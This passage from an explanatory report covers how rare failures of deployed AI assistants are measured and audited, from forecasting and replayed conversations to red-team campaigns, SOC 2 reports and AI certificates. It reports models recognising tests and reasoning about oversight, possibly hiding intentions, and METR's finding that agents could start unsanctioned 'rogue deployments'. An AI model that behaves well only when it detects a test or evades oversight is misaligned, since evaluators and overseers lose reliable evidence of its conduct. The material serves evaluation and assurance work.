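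These results are much less encouraging than Angell and colleagues' tenfold to twentyfold saving. The difference may be due to the behaviour being measured, because Angell and colleagues mostly studied whether models comply with requests that they normally refuse. When Xun and colleagues adapted the same technique, it reached the 10% threshold every time on 12 of their 21 tasks and never on the other nine. Success depended more on the kind of text than on its rarity. These tasks used replies of at most 50 tokens from a tiny model, and two more complicated behaviours in longer replies were even harder. A company therefore can't assume that a large saving for refusals will carry over to address leaks.

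### Extrapolating from near misses

A message that causes a leak once in 10,000 tries will usually look safe in a test. But if testers can measure that probability, they can use it to learn about messages they haven't tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues proposed estimating the leak probability of the worst message in a large deployment from the probabilities of the worst few in a small test.

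They give each message a score, where p is the chance that it draws the failure:

score = −log(−log p)

They then assume that, among the highest-scoring messages, the logarithm of the share that exceeds a given score falls linearly as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to rarer messages.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 messages. The most dangerous has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a leak, and the tenth most dangerous has a one in a million chance. For simplicity, the table uses the line through just those two points.

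| Messages | Leak probability exceeded by about one of them | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 9 | Forecast |

If the line holds, the quarter's 3,000,000 messages would probably include one with a leak probability of about 11%, although none of the test messages leaked even once in 1,000 tries. This forecast is for the worst message only, so the company would need a further calculation to estimate the total number of leaks.

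Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were so large that the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler forecast based on a bell curve did worse and underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line forecast.

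In most of these tests, they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single step. A model can give the same dangerous information in many other words, so this proxy misses much of the risk. In a smaller experiment, they sampled replies repeatedly and searched for a telltale word instead, and the forecasts remained accurate. Their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as their tests, whereas the deployment in the last row of the table is 3,000 times as large as its test.

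Angell and colleagues later replaced the single sentence with their own estimates for each request. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% of them to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%. The forecasts worked well, but the test was easy because each original request had 25 versions, so nearly every request in the second group had other versions of the same original in the first.

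Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, obtained much worse results on messages from real users. Using WildChat messages marked as toxic, they tried to forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to predict the worst of 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

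They trace such errors to two assumptions. One is that the straight line continues beyond the test, which it doesn't for many common distributions. The other is that the test includes the kinds of message that turn out to be the most dangerous. Suppose the assistant always leaks when a customer mentions a gift order, and one customer in 100,000 does. A test of 1,000 messages has a 1% chance of including such a message. Without one, the line describes only the other messages, and fitting it better can't reveal the gift-order fault.

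Chance also affects the slope of the line. Schwarzer and Niekum show that chance raises the forecast on average when the line is fitted to ten points in the usual way. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which were more often too high than too low. On the toxic messages, the other errors evidently outweighed this upward effect.

Their remedy is to train the model until its worst failures become easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a simple maze-like world with traps. On the toxic messages, with gentler training, the error typically fell by a factor of 3.3. Making the model more dangerous could also improve the forecast, so they try to prevent the training from doing that. Only someone who can train the model can use this method, and the company would need to reassess the model after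 retraining.

Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation partly because importance sampling produces many failures on purpose. This is harmless when a chat assistant in a test environment leaks a fictional address, but a deliberately unsafe version of an agent that can send money or delete files could do real damage during the test.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues forecast a new model's misbehaviour with a method they call deployment simulation. They choose user messages at random from a previous model's recent traffic and keep each conversation only up to the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and a grader with fixed instructions counts the known kinds. After release, they use the same grader to measure the real rates and check the forecast.

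The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. For nine of the 20 categories of misbehaviour, the team could compare the simulation with OpenAI's difficult prompts, a collection of messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Comparing the nine categories across three changes of model gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Across all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with the simulation correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

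Forecast and measured rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over all 60 combinations of category and model. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will score well.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than repeating last period's rate. It was closer for eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. The company can't know in advance which of its failure rates will change, so it would help to calculate both forecasts and investigate where they disagree. The team had registered a prediction that the simulation would be more accurate. It later corrected the comparison after finding that it had copied one of last period's rates as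 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured the simulation.

The worst forecast underestimated by a factor of 21 how often GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator. To find the cause of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment, which removed any difference in the users' messages, but the largest errors remained. If the test set-up had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

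Tools are the hardest part of the service to imitate. Replaying a customer's question about an order requires the order database as it stood on the day the customer asked, and the test must not change any real order. For coding agents used by OpenAI's staff, researchers had another model imitate the tools. A detector asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. When the researchers gave the imitating model the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool calls and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

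The company could use the method before accepting its supplier's next model. If it replayed 100,000 of last quarter's conversations and the new model leaked in one of every 500 replies, the testers would expect 200 leaks, and no customer would see them. A grader with many false alarms could still make the result unreliable, as it can with live conversations. Outsiders who lack recent logs can use public conversations, but the forecasts are less accurate. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic.

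Simulation is much less useful for very rare failures. Testers would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. They could generate many replies to each opening, but this helps only if the failure can follow almost any message. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. However, a new tool could still create failures that no old conversation would provoke.

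The audit for unfamiliar misbehaviour found nothing new in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. The team took this as evidence against any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming that the audit detects every new kind that appears at least ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption, because OpenAI knows of only one significant new kind in these deployments, the calculator behaviour. The audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release, but the team established this only in retrospect.

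### When a model recognises a test

Another advantage of replayed conversations over written tests is that they look like ordinary use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the tests. In many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests, users were trying out the model informally or wanted help with schoolwork.

A detector told to look for tests may notice things that a model busy with a task would ignore. The researchers therefore also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or about how its overseers would judge it. It reasoned about oversight in 62% to 76% of cases in two groups of alignment tests, which look for scheming and cheating, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It stated outright that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests and 0.018%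 of real conversations. For replayed conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real conversations.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose, as a worst case, that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 98.9% of them. If it passes 1,000 tests without a failure, only about 11 of those results are evidence of how it behaves in real use. With 1,000 informative tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%, but with 11 the correct bound is about 24%.

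An assistant that leaks an address because it confuses two orders probably does so whether or not it recognises a test. Recognition is a more serious problem in tests for deliberate deception. Researchers can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning, but Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

### Planned attacks

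None of these methods works well for a message that only an attacker would write, so many organisations also pay people to attack their systems. Suppose the company gives two specialists ten days and a test copy of the assistant, and they obtain no addresses in 4,000 attempts.

The rule of three can't give a success rate for real attackers here, because the attempts aren't a random sample of future attacks. The specialists chose each attempt based on earlier ones, and probably spent most of their time on a few ideas. The failed campaign shows that these two people, with this access and this much time, found no way through this version of the assistant, but someone with a different idea might succeed in an hour.

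How much this should reassure the company depends on how likely the specialists were to find a serious weakness if there was one. Suppose the company had put the probability of such a weakness at 50% before the campaign. If the campaign had an 80% chance of finding an existing weakness, finding none lowers that probability to about 17%. If it had only a 20% chance, the probability falls only to about 44%.

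To estimate that chance, the company can plant some weaknesses in the test copy without telling the specialists. Finding eight of ten would show that they can find weaknesses of that sort, though planted ones may be easier to find than real ones. Finding only two would show that the failed campaign was weak evidence. Stating the campaign's budget also makes the result easier to judge, because a reader who expects attackers to spend 100 days can see that a ten-day campaign doesn't represent them.

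Attack tests don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use, because ordinary customers rarely send the messages that attackers choose. OpenAI's difficult prompts illustrate the problem, although they came from real conversations, not a planned attack. Williams and colleagues published the results for these prompts alongside the rates in ordinary use.

| Misbehaviour and model | Bad replies to difficult prompts | Bad replies in ordinary use, per 100,000 |
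|---|---|---|
| Hateful content, GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 |
| Hateful content, GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 11.4 |

GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-5.1 on difficult prompts about hate, but the two models produced hateful content at almost the same rate in ordinary use. For violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 did worse on the difficult prompts but had a lower rate in ordinary use. No single factor could convert the test scores into rates in ordinary use, and a score of zero on the difficult prompts didn't mean a rate of zero among customers.

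A successful attack is easier to interpret than a failed one, because it proves that a weakness exists. The testers can send the same message 100 times to see how often it works. The company can then search all 3,000,000 conversations for similar messages, which takes much less work than grading them all. If the attack works half the time and 12 customers sent something equivalent by accident, those messages probably caused about six leaks last quarter. If the search finds none, the weakness has probably done little harm so far, but the company still has to repair it before an attacker finds it.

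## What should an assessment report claim, and for how long may readers rely on it?

By the end of a quarter, the company's reviewers may have a leak rate, an incident log and the results of a planned attack. Managers and customers will usually see only the reviewers' report on these results. A claim that leaves out the dates or the margin of error can mislead them even if every count behind it is right.

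### What a finding has to state

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Auditors would also list what they left out and why, for instance because the company denied them access. A sampled rate needs more detail because it depends on how the sample was drawn and graded. The table shows what the company could write for a quarter in which reviewers found six leaks.

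| Item | Entry for the assistant |
|---|---|
| System | The supplier's model version, standing instructions of 5 December, filter on, order look-up connected |
| Period | 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Population | 3,000,000 customer conversations |
| Exclusions | About 33,000 conversations from 12 February, lost in a logging fault |
| Sample | 6,000 conversations drawn at random from the remaining logs |
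| Grader | Two trained employees, who also caught all 20 leaks planted to test them |
| Result | Six leaks, or 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.04% to 0.22% |
| Known gaps | No deliberate attacks; no search for failures other than leaks of customers' details |
| Assumptions for next quarter | Same model, instructions and tools; similar customers and questions |

Small omissions matter when failures are rare. METR criticised Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a negative when it summarised an internal survey on model use. Suppose ten of the 6,000 conversations wouldn't open and the reviewers counted them as clean. If all ten contained leaks, the sample rate would be 0.27% instead of 0.1%. The reviewers should report that they read 5,990 conversations.

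METR found the case about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research inadequately supported, partly because the survey it included was small and had coarse answer options. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on that report alone. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not announce it. Readers of any assessment should likewise ask whether its evidence supports its conclusion, even if they already believe the conclusion.

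### Three statements rewritten

The first two drafts below describe a later quarter, in which the reviewers found no leaks in 6,000 conversations. The third describes the quarter with six leaks.

| Draft | Words that exceed the evidence | Supportable version |
|---|---|---|
| "The system is safe" | "Safe" covers failures nobody looked for, and "is" extends the result past the end of the period | "From 1 April to 29 June 2026, this version leaked customers' details in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations (95% confidence). We did not test other failures or deliberate attacks." |
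| "No incidents occurred" | "Occurred" includes events that nobody noticed | "By 14 July, we knew of no leak from the quarter. We found none in 6,000 randomly chosen conversations, but as many as 1,500 of the quarter's 3,000,000 could have contained one." |
| "0.1% of outputs are harmful" | "Outputs" suggests replies, "harmful" covers more than leaks, "are" has no end date, and "0.1%" has no interval | "From 1 January to 31 March 2026, an estimated 0.1% of conversations leaked another customer's details (95% interval 0.04% to 0.22%)." |

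The word "outputs" in the third draft is both vague and wrong, because the rate per reply was only about 0.0125%. The first draft also omits that management chose one in 1,000 as the limit. The reviewers can report that the assistant met the limit, but their sample can't show that the limit is low enough.

Brundage and colleagues give an example of a careful conclusion from a short outside audit. The auditor states that the evaluation lasted three weeks and used only API access, which lets other programs send requests to a model. Within those limits, the auditor found "no evidence" that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A reader would still need to know how many people looked and what they tried, because a brief search could find no evidence even if the system had this ability.

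### How accountants word the same limit

Accountants who examine security controls face a similar problem, since customers read their opinions after the period examined has ended. In OneTrust's *SOC 2 Report for Certification Automation*, a type 2 report, the audit firm Schellman gives its opinion on controls from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, which it signed on 26 May.

Under the heading "Inherent Limitations", Schellman warns that people make mistakes and can get round controls. It adds that its findings may not hold in the future, since "controls may become inadequate because of changes in conditions" or compliance with procedures may deteriorate. Its opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. The opinion also assumes that the company hosting OneTrust's software had effective controls of its own, which Schellman didn't examine. An opinion on the customer-service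 assistant would depend in much the same way on the controls of the model's supplier.

Another firm, Insight Assurance, used almost the same sentence about the future in METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), which covers the platform METR uses to test AI models. The firm's opinion describes the design of METR's controls as of 1 August 2025, but the firm signed it on 16 December. Anyone who used it that day to judge METR's current controls was already projecting four and a half months ahead.

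Two firms used nearly identical wording for two very different systems, so readers can't learn from the warning which changes would matter for either one. The company could be more specific and write that the leak rate no longer applies once the supplier replaces the model or the assistant is allowed to issue refunds.

### Letters that cover the gap

Customers often need assurance for the months after a SOC report's period ends. Providers can cover those months with a bridge letter. Kovash, a partner at the audit firm Linford & Company, gives an example in *What Are Bridge (aka Gap) Letters* (2022). A report covers the year to 30 September 2021, but the customer's financial year runs to the end of December. For the missing three months, the provider writes a letter that lists any material changes to its controls and declares that the provider knows of no others.

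The provider's management signs this letter, not the auditor, who has tested nothing since the period ended. Most letters cover no more than three months, and the AICPA's guidance on SOC reports sets no requirements for them. Kovash recommends including a disclaimer that the letter doesn't replace the report.

Kovash assumes that management knows whether its controls have changed and still work. That is plausible for a procedure such as cancelling former employees' accounts, but less so for an assistant whose model belongs to someone else. The company could truthfully write "we have changed nothing" a week after its supplier replaced the model. A letter about the assistant would be more useful if the company reran its frozen test set on the day of signing and enclosed the results.

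### When a finding expires

Reviewers found six leaks in 6,000 conversations from early 2026, and readers can rely on that count indefinitely unless somebody discovers a mistake. The claim that the assistant still leaks at about that rate may stop being true, because it depends on the assumptions in the last row of the first table. The company should give that claim an expiry date, such as the end of the next quarter, and withdraw it sooner if an assumption fails, for instance because the supplier replaces the model.

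Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for developers of the most capable models. Each certificate would name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level after a material change. They acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for a material change and warn auditors against overreacting. Auditors also have to confirm that they tested the same configuration customers use. Otherwise, a certificate could describe a test copy with a strict filter while the live system runs a looser one.

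The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, in 2025. According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from the AI vendor Fin, the certificate is valid for 12 months if technical testing takes place at least every three months. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) describes these tests as quarterly red teaming, or planned attacks. They are an advantage over a gap letter because somebody tests the agent again instead of relying on management's word.

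However, the certificate reflects only the annual audit, as the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest retest. They should also ask which model it covered. If a vendor changes its model a week after a retest, the next scheduled retest could be almost three months away.

METR's report on four AI developers gives a dated judgment rather than a certificate. METR concluded that, in February and March 2026, AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents couldn't yet make such deployments highly robust, but it expected that to change substantially within months, so a reader who cites this limit as current in late 2026 is ignoring METR's forecast.

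METR also stated near the top that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR itself judged what was important, and some details that supported its claims were removed without a note. Such a statement is still useful because without one, readers of the customer-service company's report would have no way of knowing if lawyers had removed the worst conversation.

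### Who assesses, and what they can see

How much a reader can rely on a conclusion depends on what the assessor could check. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of frontier developers. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical time and access | What could still escape the auditor | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and some internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
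| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the system's internals, incident records and staff interviews | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; surprise inspections and hardware checks | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

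In January 2026 they considered level 1 the peak of current practice and the top two levels not yet feasible. Even level 1 would cost far too much for a parcel chatbot, but the company can apply the same reasoning cheaply. If an outsider draws the sample of 6,000 conversations from the full logs herself, she doesn't have to trust the company's selection. She still needs a separate record, such as the order database's list of look-ups, to check that the logs are complete.

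The company's own staff know the assistant better than an outside assessor does and can read its logs every week, but Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit teams too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance. The company could have its staff do most of the reading and pay an outsider to draw the sample and regrade every flagged conversation and some of the unflagged ones.

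Outside assessors have interests too. METR depends on good relations with AI companies and says this affected its pilot. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, though readers can't check the judgements it describes.

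Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues say fees should never depend on the result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still hope a favourable report will bring more work. They want the field to make progress by the end of 2026 towards payment methods that don't leave auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

### How a wish for a clean result shapes the test

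A company can influence the result without falsifying anything, by choosing what the assessment covers. In the earlier stratified sample, the assistant leaked in 0.7% of conversations in which it opened an order record and in about 0.03% of the rest. Suppose a manager excludes order look-ups on the grounds that they belong to the database team. The reviewers would then correctly report a leak rate of about 0.03%, but their report would omit 70% of the leaks.

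Brundage and colleagues describe a similar danger for AI developers, where auditors may examine a well-controlled flagship product but not a riskier internal tool. Zeltser points out that a vendor picks which of its products to put forward for AIUC-1, and that the standard leaves the meaning of "AI agent" to the vendor's own interpretation. The vendor also chooses the auditor.

AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified vendors. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) says that AIUC's staff also help vendors fix gaps before testing them. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. That risk gives them a reason to be strict about insured losses,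 but less reason to care about harms that no policy covers. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says it only assesses and never advises, so its conclusions are free of conflicts of interest. But it sells these audits to vendors, who can choose another accredited firm if one is available.

A pass mark can favour the company even when the limit is strict. Suppose the limit is one leak in 1,000 conversations and the assistant's true rate is three in 1,000. If the assistant fails only when the sample shows with 95% confidence that its rate is above the limit, it has about a 3% chance of passing when reviewers read 6,000 conversations. That chance rises to about 73% if they read only 600, so the company would benefit from having fewer conversations reviewed.

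Requiring the sample to show that the rate is below the limit removes this incentive. The assistant then can't pass with 600 conversations, because even if the sample contains no leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is 0.5%. The company should choose the rule, the limit and the definition of a leak before anyone reads the conversations. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering such choices in advance.

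### Do periodic reports create false confidence?

Critics can argue that these reports leave customers worse off than no report would. Without one, a customer knows she is taking a risk and may limit what she tells the assistant. Seeing a certificate makes her less careful, but the evidence behind it comes mostly from ordinary conversations, which seldom include the rare failures and deliberate attacks that could hurt her most. She has learned to skip the standard warnings, and the model may have changed before she reads the report. Managers may relax too, and cut the monitoring that would have caught the next failure.

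In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants complain that software vendors promise SOC 2 reports within weeks or even hours, which pressures audit firms to cut corners. One describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. The article warns that a poor report can leave a company unaware of its own weaknesses. These accountants compete with the cheap providers they criticise, and they offer no figures on how many reports are deficient.

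Methods for assessing AI systems are less established. Rao and colleagues call best practices and validated methods for monitoring deployed AI "nascent", so a polished report can make the field look more mature than it is. Brundage and colleagues want many more audits, but they also fear that audits could become a box-ticking exercise in which companies work to satisfy the measure instead of reducing the risk.

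Defenders can reply that managers have to decide whether to keep the assistant running anyway, and without a report they would rely on complaints and impressions. A bounded claim can support that decision if the company settles beforehand what it will do with each result. For 6,000 conversations and a limit of one leak in 1,000, the rule could be:

| Leaks found | What the sample shows, at 95% confidence | Decision |
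|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | The rate was below the limit | Continue |
| 2 to 10 | The rate could have been on either side | Re-test with a larger sample, and mask addresses meanwhile |
| 11 or more | The rate was above the limit | Switch off the order look-up until engineers repair the fault |

This rule often delays a decision. An assistant whose leak rate is half the limit has only a 20% chance of passing the first time. If the company re-tests it on 24,000 new conversations and judges them separately from the first sample, it has about an 84% chance of passing the re-test. Managers who find this too slow can pay for a larger sample at the start.

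The criticism that assessments create false confidence is strongest against certificates shown to buyers without a rate, a bound or a date. It is much weaker against a report tied to a rule under which the results can lead to restriction as well as approval. It helps to ask managers, before the review starts, which result would make them restrict the assistant. If they can't name one, the criticism applies to that report too.

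Even a good result supports only decisions that the evidence covers. Finding no leaks in 6,000 conversations would justify letting the assistant answer questions about parcels for another quarter, provided the system and its users stay much the same. The reviewers didn't test how well it resists attackers or handles money, so the result wouldn't justify cancelling the next planned test attack or letting the assistant issue refunds.
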